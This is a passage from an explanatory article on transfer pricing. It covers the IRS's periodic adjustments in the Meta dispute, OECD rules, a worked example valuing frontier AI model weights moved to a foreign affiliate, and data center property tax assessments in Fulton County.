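Even if an affiliate falls outside the range, the IRS must accept the price if the parent supplied the same technology to an unrelated company on similar terms at an arm's length price. Stevens and Armitage say the equivalent exception for licenses rarely applies because such deals are uncommon.

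Another exception applies if the ratio would fall back inside the range without the profits from the affiliate's ordinary work. In the phone example, removing those profits lowers the Year 6 ratio from 2.20 to about 1.6, which is still too high. The IRS also makes no adjustment if the extra profit came from an extraordinary event that the group didn't control and couldn't reasonably have anticipated. In a variation on the phone example, rivals suffer severe supply problems and the company's market share jumps, so the original price stands. Finally, if the ratio stays inside the range in each of the first ten years of substantial sales, the IRS makes no adjustment for later years.

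For licenses outside cost sharing, the IRS compares profits with the forecast instead. The eCFR describes a US drug company that licenses a migraine drug to its European subsidiary for a royalty of 3.9 percent. If total profits after five years are 4 percent above the forecast, the royalty stands, because profits are within 80 to 120 percent of the forecast, provided the companies also meet conditions on contracts and records. If profits are double the forecast, the IRS can raise the royalty for the year under examination but not for earlier years. The phone company's $302 million, by contrast, covered every year since the arrangement began.

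### The IRS changes its mind about "income"

The IRS has not always treated actual profits as decisive. In a 2007 memo, its lawyers said that "income" generally meant the profits that a company would "reasonably and conscientiously have projected" at the time of the deal. They treated actual profits as provisional evidence of what the company should have projected, and the company could rebut that evidence.

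Blessing's memo of January 2025 reversed this. It concerns a company that used forecasts to price its technology under the income method, then earned far more than it had projected. If none of the exceptions applies, the company can't defeat a periodic adjustment by proving that its original price was at arm's length. The memo treats actual profits as "determinative", but companies may not use them in their own defense because, in Blessing's reading, Congress gave that power only to the IRS.

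Blessing also reads the exception for unforeseeable events narrowly. On this reading, the exception would not protect a drug maker whose medicine won approval for a second disease if the company had thought this possible when it made the deal. It also would not protect revenue that a company had told investors was possible but left out of its forecast as too unlikely.

That could matter for Meta, because Facebook had shown outside investors the plan that included the "Other Revenue" Pugh left out of the valuation. On Blessing's reading, Meta could have trouble claiming that later revenue of that kind was unforeseeable.

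The memo is not binding precedent, and a court can disagree with it. But it was the IRS's stated position when the agency sent Meta the new bill eight months later.

### The OECD's version

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes transfer pricing guidelines that most large trading countries follow. Since 2018 these have included special rules for hard-to-value intangibles. An intangible falls under these rules if, when it changed hands, it had no reliable comparables and either its future income or the assumptions used to value it were highly uncertain. Unreleased model weights would often meet this definition. Blessing notes that the guidelines do not bind the IRS or US courts.

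The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022) allow a tax authority to treat later profits as presumptive evidence that the original price was wrong, which is close to the IRS's position in 2007. The company can respond by showing how it made its forecast and why events turned out differently. If the authority revises the price, it still has to consider how likely those profits looked at the time of the transfer, and can't just replace the forecast with them.

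The authority must leave the price alone if the later results would change it by no more than 20 percent. If a company sold technology to its affiliate for $100 million and the later results imply a price of $115 million, the original price stands. If they imply $130 million, the company needs another exemption. It qualifies for one if the tax authorities of the countries involved approved the pricing in advance, or if sales to outside customers began more than five years ago and results over the first five years stayed within 20 percent of the forecast.

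The remaining exemption covers companies that have good records and can show that the gap came from an event nobody could have foreseen, or from a foreseeable outcome whose probability they had estimated fairly. A drug maker whose trials finish early, for example, doesn't qualify unless it can show that it had allowed for this or that nobody could have foreseen it.

| | US, cost sharing | US, licenses | OECD |
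|---|---|---|---|
| Range with no adjustment | Return ratio of 0.667 to 1.5 | Profits at 80 to 120 percent of forecast | Price change of up to 20 percent |
| Use of later profits | Basis for a new price | Basis for a new price | Evidence that the company can rebut |
| Success at odds the company had judged fairly | No exception | No exception | Original price stands |

### Meta's arguments and the IRS's replies

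Meta argues first that the court has already decided the question. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Fights $16 Billion Deficiency on Heels of Tax Court Ruling* (2025), Meta's petition relies on collateral estoppel and res judicata, two doctrines that stop parties from reopening an issue or a claim that a court has settled. Moses reported that Meta complained in June 2026 that the IRS was valuing the same intangibles again by a different method.

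Moses (2026) reports in *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling* that the IRS says the 2025 opinion doesn't stop it from making adjustments based on transactions over the life of the arrangement. The regulations support this position by allowing an adjustment even when the year of the original transfer is closed. Blessing adds that a "prior resolution" of that year doesn't prevent an adjustment either, although it is less clear that this covers a judgment after a full trial.

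Pugh's valuation depended on what a sensible forecaster would have expected in September 2010, so the court did not have to decide what the Irish subsidiary's profits in 2018 meant for the price, which favors the IRS. But a periodic adjustment starts by revaluing the technology as of the original date. If $7.786 billion was the arm's length price on that day, it is odd to say that a much higher figure was too. Blessing answers that unrelated companies could have agreed on a payment that varied with income, which has no single correct value in advance. But Facebook and its subsidiary did not choose that kind of payment.

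Meta's other main argument is that the regulations are invalid because they conflict with section 482 itself and with section 6501(a), which sets the usual deadline for assessing tax, and because the Treasury adopted them without proper reasoning or procedure. Stevens and Armitage similarly argue that nothing in the 1986 law or its history lifts the deadline or lets the IRS turn a lump sum into a royalty. Congress did write that a lump sum counts as a stream of payments in section 367(d), which covers a different kind of transfer to a foreign company. This is awkward for the IRS because it shows that Congress knew how to grant this power.

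In September 2026 the IRS replied that Meta was recycling arguments the Ninth Circuit appeals court had already rejected, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*. In 2019 that court upheld another cost sharing rule, challenged by the chip maker Altera, even though the IRS had no comparable deals between unrelated companies to support it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a law themselves instead of deferring to an agency. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks this could cast doubt on *Altera*, although the Tax Court cited *Altera* favorably in 2025.

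The Tax Court's rulings in 2026 dealt with preliminary matters. In June it said it could not hear Meta's challenge to the interest until it had decided whether Meta owed more tax (Pinner, 2026, *Tax Court Tosses Meta's Interest Claim In $16B Dispute*). In August Meta failed to make the IRS accept "selective quotes" from the earlier trial as true (Olivo, 2026, *Meta Can't Force Stipulation Of Facts In $16B Tax Court Fight*). In the autumn Meta and the IRS were still arguing over whether the regulations are valid.

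### Better information, or a tax on luck

The best argument for hindsight is that the company knows much more than the tax official. The White Paper called inquiries into what a company believed at the time "often fruitless", and the first Facebook trial supports this, since the court had to work out fifteen years later why somebody had added a line to a forecast. Actual profits, by contrast, are recorded in the accounts. Curtis and colleagues argue that periodic adjustments are mostly rote calculation and leave little room for manipulation. This is true of the ratio but less so of the new price, which still requires a forecast for the remaining years and a judgment about what counts as an ordinary return.

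Repricing in hindsight can also penalize a company that priced its technology honestly and then got lucky. Suppose a technology has one chance in ten of earning profits worth $10 billion and will otherwise earn nothing. Ignoring development costs, a fair price is $1 billion. If the technology succeeds, the IRS can raise the price to almost $10 billion, and the exception for unforeseeable events won't apply, because the company knew that success was possible. Under the OECD's guidelines, a company that had recorded a fair estimate of the odds could keep the original price.

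The problem with the OECD's approach is that the official can't observe the odds. If the company privately thought the chance of success was one in two, a fair price was $5 billion, but a success looks the same whether the odds were one in ten or one in two. An authority could learn something from a company's record over many transfers, since honest one-in-ten bets should not succeed half the time, but a company that has made only one or two large transfers has no such record.

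Periodic adjustments also let the IRS reprice old deals. Meta's bill concerns profits earned seven to nine years after the transfer, and if the ratio did leave the range in 2017, the IRS can keep adjusting for as long as the arrangement lasts. A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing at the start to pay its parent a share of profits instead of a fixed sum, but it then gives up the chance to keep most of any unexpected profits abroad.

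The other country may not accept the new price either. If the IRS decides that an Irish company should have paid its US parent another $1 billion, the United States taxes that amount at 21 percent. If Ireland has already taxed it at 12.5 percent and doesn't allow a matching deduction, the group pays $335 million in total. Tax treaties provide for negotiations to prevent this, and Blessing says US negotiators should take account of both the American regulations and the OECD guidelines. But a country that follows the OECD guidelines may see no reason to refund tax because of an adjustment that its own rules would not permit.

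### When the asset disappoints

Repricing with hindsight would be fairer on average if it lowered prices after failures as well as raising them after successes. Suppose ten companies each pay $1 billion for a technology with a one-in-ten chance of success, for a fair total of $10 billion, and one of them succeeds. If the IRS then raises the successful company's price to $10 billion, the total stays the same only if it refunds the other nine. Without the refunds, the total is $19 billion.

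The US rule formally works both ways, but an affiliate whose technology fails is unlikely to benefit. The range has a lower limit, and an adjustment can be negative, in which case the parent owes money back to the affiliate. However, the IRS can't treat a low ratio as a trigger during the first five years of substantial sales, and weights that become outdated within months would rarely last that long. After that, the IRS decides whether to adjust, and a negative adjustment would reduce the revenue it collects. The company can't demand an adjustment or cite the poor results to justify a lower price.

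The IRS does have a reason to act when the technology came from abroad, because a US subsidiary deducts its royalty from its US income, so a lower royalty would mean more US tax. In another example in the regulations, a foreign parent licenses an air-filtering process to its US subsidiary, which earns $30 million in four years instead of the projected $60 million. The IRS does not adjust the royalty, but only because an earthquake had damaged the subsidiary's factory. If the shortfall had happened because customers did not want the process, the IRS could have cut the royalty.

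## Pricing model weights moved inside a corporate group: a worked example

Courts have valued a social network, heart implants and soft drink recipes that moved between companies in the same group. The same methods would apply to the weights of a frontier model. In this hypothetical example, a US lab has finished training a model and gives a foreign affiliate the rights to it everywhere outside the United States. In the first year the affiliate expects $8 billion of revenue and $5 billion of costs, mostly for chips, electricity and staff. Independent companies that host and resell software earn about 12 percent on their costs, so a routine return on the affiliate's work would be $0.6 billion. The remaining $2.4 billion of its expected $3 billion profit is above the routine return.

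The affiliate's country taxes profit at 15 percent, and the United States taxes it at 21 percent. The group therefore saves about $60 million in tax for every $1 billion the affiliate underpays its parent, leaving aside the special US rules for foreign income. Depending on the valuation method, the rights could be worth between $0.2 billion and $8.6 billion. Using the lowest value instead of the highest would save the group about $500 million in tax.

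### A license, a copy or access

The price depends first on what the affiliate received. It might have an exclusive license to copy, run and adapt the weights and to let others use them. It might have only a copy that it may run but not resell, as with purchased accounting software. Or the weights might stay on the parent's servers in Virginia, with the affiliate forwarding its customers' queries.

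*AI Training Data and Transfer Pricing* (2026), by the tax lawyers Pastore, Osborn and Giardelli, explains how US regulations classify these deals. The rules for "digital content" distinguish between copyright rights, copies, know-how and development services. On-demand access over a network is a cloud transaction, which always counts as a service.

| What the affiliate gets | Likely US category | Basis for the price | Can the IRS reprice it from later profits? |
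|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right to copy, run and adapt the weights | Intangible property | Similar licenses, or the profit the model earns | Yes |
| One copy to run | Goods, like packaged software | Prices of similar copies | Not if the category stands |
| Access to the parent's servers | Service | Fees or markups of similar service companies | Not if the category stands |

Pastore and colleagues expect an intangible to attract a higher price and closer scrutiny than a service, although in theory the category should not change the value, because the same model earns the same money. Comparable service companies usually own no unusual technology, so they earn less. US rules even let companies supply some routine services to affiliates at cost, but running a frontier model would hardly count as routine. The IRS can also look for an intangible embedded in a service.

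How a payment is classified affects the tax as well as the price. US law generally assigns a royalty to the country where the licensee uses the right, and a service fee to the country where the supplier does the work. A royalty for rights used abroad is therefore foreign income, while a fee for running servers in Virginia is US income. The classification thus affects how much credit the parent can claim for foreign taxes.

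The digital content rules may not cover model weights. They apply only to material that copyright protects, or would protect if it had not expired or the owner had not given it up. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because a training algorithm, not a human author, sets the numbers. If it doesn't, older principles apply. Under those principles, a trade secret can count as property, and transferring exclusive rights to it is a sale if the transfer lasts for the secret's whole useful life and a license if it is shorter. By that test, a three-year exclusive "license" to a model that will be obsolete in two years could be a sale.

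A lab can also change the category by moving its servers. If it keeps the weights in Virginia because it fears theft, the affiliate gets a service. In the example, the affiliate gets an exclusive license and runs the model on its own servers.

### Who earned the profit

The license gives the affiliate legal rights to the model, but many tax authorities will not let it keep the profit just for that reason. Under the OECD's guidelines, tax authorities examine which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit an intangible, a test that tax advisers call DEMPE after the initials. Each company then earns a return for the work it does, the assets it uses and the risks it controls.

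| Function | What it means for a frontier model | Who does it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Designing the model, choosing data, running the training | Parent |
| Enhance | Further training, new languages and tools | Mostly the parent |
| Maintain | Fixing faults and keeping quality steady | Both |
| Protect | Guarding the file, fighting lawsuits | Parent |
| Exploit | Selling and running the model | Affiliate |

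An affiliate that contributes only money earns little under this test. Suppose the affiliate had paid $0.8 billion toward the research but employed nobody who could judge whether a training run was worth its cost. It would earn a return on its money, perhaps 10 percent or $80 million a year, and the company that controlled the research would take the rest of the $2.4 billion. If the affiliate could not judge the financial risk either, it would earn only a risk-free rate. To claim more than a return on its money, it would need people with the authority to start and stop training runs.

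US rules give more weight to legal ownership and contracts. Pastore and colleagues warn that some countries read the OECD test in ways that conflict with the US regulations, so two countries can tax the same profit. They note that the OECD has no similar test for services, which gives a lab another reason to prefer selling access.

Advisers from the accounting firm KPMG argue in Bloomberg Government's *How Will Generative AI Affect Value Chains and Transfer Pricing?* (2025) that AI may turn routine jobs such as data analysis and procurement into important sources of profit. They expect less disruption at companies that develop models, because their new technology usually fits the ownership structure they already have. Still, if the affiliate's purchasing staff secured scarce chips a year before rivals could, the affiliate would have a fair argument for a markup of more than 12 percent on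 its costs.

### Training data from the affiliate

If the parent trained the model on the affiliate's records of customer conversations, it owes the affiliate something too. Pastore and colleagues examine a similar case, in which a US company trains a model on user data that its European subsidiary owns. Copyright usually does not protect such data, so the digital content rules do not cover it. If the subsidiary sends the parent a copy of a secret dataset, the data is probably intangible property. If the parent trains the model on the subsidiary's servers and takes back only the changed weights, the deal looks more like a service. European privacy law may require this second arrangement. But the IRS or a European authority could reply that the parent still took something from the subsidiary, because training on the data changed the model.

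The category matters less in a cost sharing arrangement, because the subsidiary is entitled to an arm's length payment whether the data is a platform contribution or an "operating contribution". Which of the two it is depends on how close the data is to the development work.

The parent is buying the affiliate's data here, so the IRS gains from a low price and the European authority from a high one. The group gains from a low price for the weights the parent transfers out and a high price for the data it brings in, so a tax official should compare the two prices. If the data was valuable because it made the model much better, the model must be worth a lot.

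The lab could test how much the European data improves the model by training two small models, one with the data and one without. Turning the difference in test scores into revenue would still take some guesswork. Pastore and colleagues add that training doesn't use data up, which could justify a lower price, although data may also gain value as more people work with it.

### What the model cost to build

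The final training run cost $0.5 billion. All the research behind the model, including failed runs, cost $2 billion. If foreign markets bring 40 percent of the benefit, the affiliate's share of the cost is $0.2 billion or $0.8 billion, depending on which total the appraiser uses.

Failed runs belong in the cost if a competent rival starting from the same point would have had to make them too. An oil company that finds oil with one well in four has to drill four to get a productive one. Similarly, a lab that succeeds once in four attempts at $0.5 billion each has spent $2 billion on a working model. The cost excludes runs for unrelated projects, such as an abandoned music generator.

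The $2 billion is still only a rough guide to what a replacement would cost today. The parent now knows which designs fail, so it could probably repeat the successful run for about $0.5 billion. A rival with newer chips and a few years of published research might need between $0.5 billion and $2 billion.

Taking 40 percent of the cost also understates what the affiliate would lose without a license, because it would have to build the whole model for $2 billion. If the work took a year, it would also lose the first year's profit, worth about $2 billion today at a discount rate of 18 percent. The affiliate would therefore be better off paying up to about $4 billion for a license than rebuilding the model, provided the model earned that much.

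A costly training run can also produce a model that nobody wants. The OECD's guidelines discourage pricing intangibles from their development costs because cost and value are often unrelated. A lab would still like the cost approach, because it gives the lowest figures in the example.

### What the model will earn

The income approach starts from the $2.4 billion. Call this first-year profit C and assume that it arrives at the end of the year. Each year after that, the profit shrinks by a share d as better models appear. With a discount rate of r, the value today is:

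V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 − d)/(1 + r)² + C(1 − d)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 + r). An endless sum of this kind equals its first term divided by one minus the multiplier. One minus the multiplier is (r + d)/(1 + r), so the (1 + r) cancels and leaves:

V = C/(r + d)

The yearly decline has the same effect as adding d to the discount rate. If d is zero, the formula becomes C/r, the value of a constant profit that never ends.

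| Value of the foreign rights, $ billion | d = 80% | d = 50% | d = 25% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 12% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| r = 18% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| r = 24% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

In the dispute over Facebook's 2010 transfer to Ireland, the two sides fought hard over the discount rate, r. That rate matters much less for weights that age quickly. With d at 50 percent, cutting r from 18 to 12 percent raises the value by only a tenth, because about 82 percent of the value comes from the first two years. Cutting d from 50 to 10 percent, with r at 18 percent, multiplies the value by 2.4. A tax official with limited time should therefore focus on estimating d.

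The formula can also include the risk that somebody steals the weights. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year after the first of a leak that permanently ends the profit. Expected profit then falls by 55 percent a year instead of 50 in the first case, and by 19 percent instead of 10 in the second. At an 18 percent discount rate, the value drops from $3.5 billion to $3.3 billion in the first case and from $8.6 billion to $6.5 billion in the second. An appraiser who has already raised the discount rate to account for leaks should not also raise d for them.

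C is also hard to estimate. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. An appraiser who deducted all of those costs would find no profit to value. But much of a lab's research spending goes to models it has not released yet, and the appraiser should deduct that spending only if the valuation also includes income from those models.

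### Whether successors count

A high d makes sense if the rights cover only this model, since customers switch soon after a better one comes out, but a low d is more suitable if the income includes successors built on the model, because the lab may keep selling models in that family for a decade.

Labs can build on an old model by training it further, using it to write or grade training data for the next model, or training a smaller model to imitate its answers. The license might permit all of this or only allow the affiliate to run the model. If the affiliate has to buy each successor separately, its profit from this license ends when customers switch to a newer model, and a d of 50 percent or more is reasonable.

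If the license does cover successors, $8.6 billion is still too high, because it counts the successors' profits but not the cost of the research that produced them. Suppose the affiliate pays $0.8 billion toward that research in the first year, and both profit and research spending shrink by 10 percent a year. C falls to $1.6 billion and V to $5.7 billion. Judge Pugh took broadly this approach in the Facebook case, counting income far into the future but subtracting the Irish affiliate's share of development costs.

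Even $5.7 billion may credit the old model with too much, because the lab might have built an equally good successor without it, only later or at greater cost. If the old model saved six months of work, it should get credit for about six months of the successor's profit. The IRS should ask for the lab's training records, which would show which weights each new model started from and where its training data came from. It should also read what the lab tells investors, because a lab that tells them its lead builds up from one model to the next can't easily claim to the IRS that every generation starts afresh.

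### What other deals show

Labs rarely sell exclusive rights to their best models to strangers, so an appraiser has to make do with deals that include other things.

In 2024, Microsoft reportedly paid the startup Inflection about $650 million, and Google reportedly paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion. Each buyer got a license to the startup's models and hired its leaders and other staff. The prices covered the chance to hire scarce researchers, money for the startups' investors, and the weights. Subtracting the first two amounts would give a lower value for the weights, but the licenses were non-exclusive, and exclusive ones would have cost more.

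Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models look closer to the example because they cover a leading lab's technology. But Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute. The two companies could lower the prices of both the models and the compute, or raise both, without changing the overall bargain.

API prices, which customers pay to use a model over the internet, are public and plentiful. They are useful for forecasting revenue, but they are not prices for the weights alone, because they also cover chips, electricity, support and sales. In the example, customers pay the affiliate $8 billion, of which only $2.4 billion is profit above the routine return.

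Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, often for free, and may do so to sell cloud services, attract researchers or weaken a rival. Nobody can charge much extra for weights that every competitor has, so a price of zero for open weights does not show that secret weights are worthless. But open models limit what the lab can charge, since customers will pay it only for how much better its model is than the best free alternative. They also provide evidence about d. If free models usually match a new frontier model within a year, a decline of 10 percent a year is hard to defend for that model on its own.

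### Medtronic's patent license

The central issue in a tax dispute between the IRS and Medtronic, which makes heart and nerve implants, is how far a court will rely on an imperfect comparable. Medtronic's US parent licensed technology to a manufacturing company in Puerto Rico, and the IRS challenged the royalties for 2005 and 2006. Medtronic used as its comparable a license of its patents to an unrelated company, Siemens Pacesetter.

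Chief Judge Colloton (2025), writing for the Eighth Circuit appeals court in *Medtronic, Inc, etc. v. CIR*, rejected that license as a comparable. Pacesetter received only patents, while the Puerto Rican company also received know-how, trade secrets and regulatory approvals. Pacesetter's average profit margin on the products was 29 percent, compared with Medtronic's 54 percent. Medtronic proposed to adjust for the difference, but Colloton held that the regulations allow adjustments only for different circumstances, and that the intangibles themselves must have similar profit potential. The Tax Court had also used the Pacesetter license as the "starting point" of a three-step method that Medtronic had proposed as a fallback, and Colloton rejected that too.

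| Stage of the Medtronic dispute | Royalty on devices | Royalty on leads (the wires) | Profit left in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agreement over the 2002 return | 44% | 26% | 44.4% |
| Tax Court's first ruling | 44% | 22% | 45.9% |
| Tax Court's second ruling | 48.8% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| IRS's proposal | Not a fixed rate | Not a fixed rate | 12–14% |

By the same reasoning, a lab could not take the Inflection price, subtract an estimate for the staff and use the remainder to value a much more profitable model. Free open-weight models would also fail the profit test.

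Colloton was more lenient toward the IRS's method, which compared the Puerto Rican company's profits with those of five other device makers. The Tax Court had rejected these five partly because they also made simpler products. Colloton held that they need only be "sufficiently similar", since operating profits vary less with the product than prices do. The IRS could therefore compare the AI affiliate with ordinary hosting companies and software resellers, even if none of them sells a frontier model.

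If the AI affiliate had to pay for foreign copyright claims or for harm caused by the model, it could still argue that it bears unusual risks and should earn more than a routine return. In Medtronic's case, the comparable risk was faulty products. The IRS's expert put the Puerto Rican company's yearly risk at about $25 million, while Medtronic's expert put it at $220 million to $235 million. The Tax Court never decided the amount, and Colloton told it to do so.

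Colloton also wanted to know whether Medtronic could have made the devices at another plant, and at what cost. A parent that can easily replace its affiliate has no reason to leave it a large profit. Replacing a specialized factory takes years, but a lab that can rent servers abroad could replace its affiliate much faster. This supports the IRS's case for leaving the affiliate less profit.

The Eighth Circuit sent the case back to the Tax Court in September 2025 and refused Medtronic's request for a rehearing that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies Medtronic Bid to Rethink Transfer Pricing Case* (2025). The appeals court had now rejected the Tax Court's answer twice. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Transfer Pricing in Transition?* (2025) contrasts the Tax Court's readiness to work out its own royalty in Medtronic with its caution in Facebook, where it kept the IRS's method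 and corrected the inputs. A judge pricing weights would probably follow the Facebook approach, so the dispute would mainly be about d.

### Coca-Cola's bottlers

Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates make the concentrate for its drinks and sell it to bottlers. In 1996 the company and the IRS settled a dispute over the affiliates' profits with a formula called 10-50-50. According to Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*, the affiliates kept 10 percent of their sales and split the remaining profit equally with the US parent.

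The AI affiliate has $8 billion of sales and $3 billion of operating profit. Under the formula, it would keep 10 percent of sales, or $0.8 billion, plus half of the remaining $2.2 billion of profit. The parent would get the other $1.1 billion, compared with $2.4 billion under the routine-return approach. With r at 18 percent and d at 50 percent, the formula would cut the value of the rights from $3.5 billion to $1.6 billion.

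For 2007 to 2009 the IRS dropped the formula for seven affiliates and compared their profits with those of independent Coca-Cola bottlers. The change moved about $9 billion of income to the United States and added about $2.7 billion of tax, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*. Bottling differs from making concentrate, but the bottlers sold the same drinks under the same brands. The Tax Court upheld the change in 2020. The IRS needed no comparable for the brand or the secret recipe, because it priced the affiliates' ordinary work and assigned the rest of the profit to the brand's owner.

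At the appeal hearing on June 25, 2026, Coca-Cola mainly attacked the IRS's sudden change of method. Its lawyer said that the IRS had not challenged the formula during a decade of audits and still applied it to 11 of the company's 18 concentrate makers. The government replied that the 1996 agreement settled only the years up to 1995, that it later protected Coca-Cola only from penalties, and that each tax year is judged separately. Judges questioned both sides and pressed Coca-Cola on the lack of evidence about how the affiliates differed.

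Coca-Cola has deposited $6 billion with the IRS and could owe another $14 billion if it loses, according to *Coca-Cola's $20B tax fight reaches federal appeals court this week* (Randall, 2026). The total far exceeds the original bill because the company kept using the disputed method in later years. Coca-Cola (2026) still described the dispute as ongoing in its quarterly report for the period to July 3.

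### Splitting the profit

The income method suited Facebook's case because its Irish company had contributed no unusual technology. A profit split is a better fit for a lab with researchers in London, user data in Dublin and chips in Norway, because more than one of its companies may have contributed something unusual. Each company first earns a routine return on its ordinary work, and the companies then divide the remaining profit according to the value of their unusual contributions.

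Suppose the lab's worldwide profit above routine returns is $6 billion, with $2.4 billion, or 40 percent, earned abroad. The companies often have no market price for their contributions, so they use development spending as a stand-in. The US parent spent $1.6 billion of the $2 billion research budget, including $1.2 billion on compute. The British company spent $0.3 billion on researchers, and the Irish company spent $0.1 billion collecting and preparing data.

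| Company | Profit if compute counts, $ billion | Profit if compute does not count, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| US parent | 4.80 | 3.00 |
| British research company | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Irish data company | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The parent has a good argument for counting compute, because it paid for the failed runs and would have lost the money if every run had failed. The British company can reply that anyone with enough money can rent chips, but few people know what to do with them. The choice matters a great deal at a real lab such as OpenAI, where close to half of total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its main compute supplier, according to the accounts that capefearadvisors describe.

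The Norwegian company would normally get no share of the $6 billion. Outside firms also rent out chips, so their prices or profits can set the Norwegian company's routine return. It would have a stronger claim to a share if it had reserved scarce capacity years ahead at its own risk.

Spending is also a crude measure of contribution. A cheap idea from two British researchers might have made the model work, and the Irish data might have cost little to collect because customers produced it for free. A profit split needs no outside comparable for the weights, but it requires the tax authority to judge who contributed what within a research team, and each country has a reason to value its own people's work highly.

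### Royalties and advance agreements

The lab could avoid forecasting d by charging a yearly royalty instead of a lump sum. In the example, a royalty of 30 percent of foreign revenue would bring the parent $2.4 billion in the first year and less as sales fell. If the model lasted longer than expected, the parent would automatically receive more, so the IRS would have less reason to reprice the deal later, as it did when it billed Meta $16 billion. But a fixed percentage of revenue wouldn't adjust to changes in the affiliate's costs. If cheaper chips cut those costs from $5 billion to $4 billion while revenue stayed the same, the affiliate's profit above a routine return would rise to $3.5 billion, and the royalty would still be $2.4 billion. The license would also have to specify whether the royalty applied to successor models.

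Pastore and colleagues suggest a bilateral advance pricing agreement, in which the company and both countries' tax authorities agree on how to classify the transfer and what price to use. This would prevent one country from taxing the transfer as a license while the other taxes it as a service. Such agreements often take years to negotiate, by which time the model may be obsolete, so they would have to set a method for a series of models rather than a price for one model. Justen Ghwee, a tax adviser whom Thomson Reuters quotes on the Coca-Cola case, warns that once an agreement expires, the method "is no longer protected".

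## Data centers on the property tax roll: Fulton County, Chicago and Louisiana

US counties, cities and school districts tax data centers every year on a value that a local official sets. The official's value for one Microsoft site near Chicago differed from the company's by more than $600 million.

### How the bill is worked out

An official called an assessor estimates what the property would sell for. Many states tax only a share of that amount, the assessed value, and local governments apply their rates to it. They often quote these rates in mills, where one mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value. Georgia taxes 40 percent of market value, so a $400,000 house has an assessed value of $160,000. Fulton County charges 8.87 mills, according to *Fulton's 2027 budget rides data center wave* (Clark, 2026), so the owner pays the county about $1,420 a year before exemptions. Schools and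 cities add their own rates.

An owner who thinks the value is too high can appeal, usually to a local board and then to a state tribunal or a court. A successful appeal can raise other owners' taxes. Suppose a town needs $10 million a year and its taxable property consists of $300 million of homes and a $200 million data center. The tax rate is 2 percent, and the data center pays $4 million. If the owner gets the data center's value cut to $100 million, the town has to charge 2.5 percent to raise the same money. The data center's bill falls to $2.5 million, while the bill on a $300,000 house rises from $6,000 to $7,500.

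Illinois works much like this because local governments there decide how much to collect, and the rate is then set to raise that amount. In Georgia, local governments set the rate, so a reduction first lowers their revenue, and other owners pay more only if the rate goes up.

### Fulton County's new values

Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, listed a four-building campus owned by the developer QTS at about $223 million on its tax roll in January 2026, although company officials had called it a multibillion-dollar investment. The county listed a working 200,000-square-foot center owned by DataBank at $16 million. DataBank had paid $10.9 million for the site three years earlier, which leaves about $5 million for the building. These figures come from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution article *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* (2026).

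Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, complained that appraisers ignored the values developers gave when applying for tax breaks. Those values may be too high, since a developer asking for a tax break wants the investment to look large. The county's chief appraiser replied that its commercial values had passed a state review in 2024. But the newspaper had found in 2018 that about two-thirds of 264 large commercial properties sold for at least 50 percent more than the county's value.

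Robb Pitts, who chairs the Fulton County commission, received hundreds of complaints about data center values and set up a working group, according to Atlanta Daily World's *Fulton County Chair Robb Pitts’ Data Centers Appraisals Could Yield $85 Million*. On June 4, 2026, the Board of Assessors approved a new method. The board's chair, Lee Morris, described it as an income approach based on each center's megawatts, according to 95.5 WSB's *Fulton County approves tax rates, changes data center appraisal method* (2026). Landlords of large data centers usually charge for electrical capacity rather than floor space, so an assessor who knows the capacity can estimate the rent without seeing the lease.

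Pitts spoke of a jump from under $100 million to over $5 billion. In August, Commissioner Bob Ellis presented figures from the assessor's office that show a smaller increase, according to AJC's *Fulton seeks to stop tax breaks for new data centers near Atlanta* (2026).

| What the figure covers | 2025 value | 2026 value |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five data centers (Pitts, June) | Under $100 million | Over $5 billion |
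| All data centers, without equipment (Ellis, August) | Under $760 million | $3.8 billion |
| Equipment inside them (Ellis, August) | About $1.2 billion | $4.2 billion |

Pitts's starting figure looks too low, since the QTS campus alone was on the roll for more than twice as much. Ellis's figures are more reliable, but they include many centers that had recently opened, so part of the increase comes from new construction.

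Pitts expected the $5 billion to bring in about $87 million a year, half of it for schools, according to WSB-TV's *Fulton County targets data centers with $5 billion tax assessment* (2026). That implies a combined tax of about 1.7 percent of market value, so cutting a valuation by $1 billion saves the owner roughly $17 million a year. Morris's estimate of $46 million for the county's own operations is harder to explain, because the county's rate of 8.87 mills on 40 percent of $5 billion comes to less than $18 million.

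County leaders were sure that the owners would appeal and planned to hire specialist lawyers. Morris suggested that the final value might be $4.9 billion. Local news through November reported no appeal results. The proposed 2027 budget nevertheless assumes 7 percent growth in taxable value, partly because several data centers are due to open. Clark reports that county staff consider that estimate high and risky.

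### Three methods, six answers

A hypothetical data center with a capacity of 50 megawatts (50,000 kilowatts) shows how much a valuation depends on the method. The land cost $30 million, the bare building $70 million, and the generators, chillers and other power and cooling systems $400 million. The building and systems have lost 10 percent of their value to age. The calculation excludes the servers, which belong to the tenants.

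| Approach | What the appraiser counts | Value, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Land and bare building | 93 |
| Cost | Land, building, power and cooling | 453 |
| Market | Sales of empty centers, at $7,000 per kilowatt | 350 |
| Market | Sales of leased centers, at $13,000 per kilowatt | 650 |
| Income | Rent for space and power | 600 |
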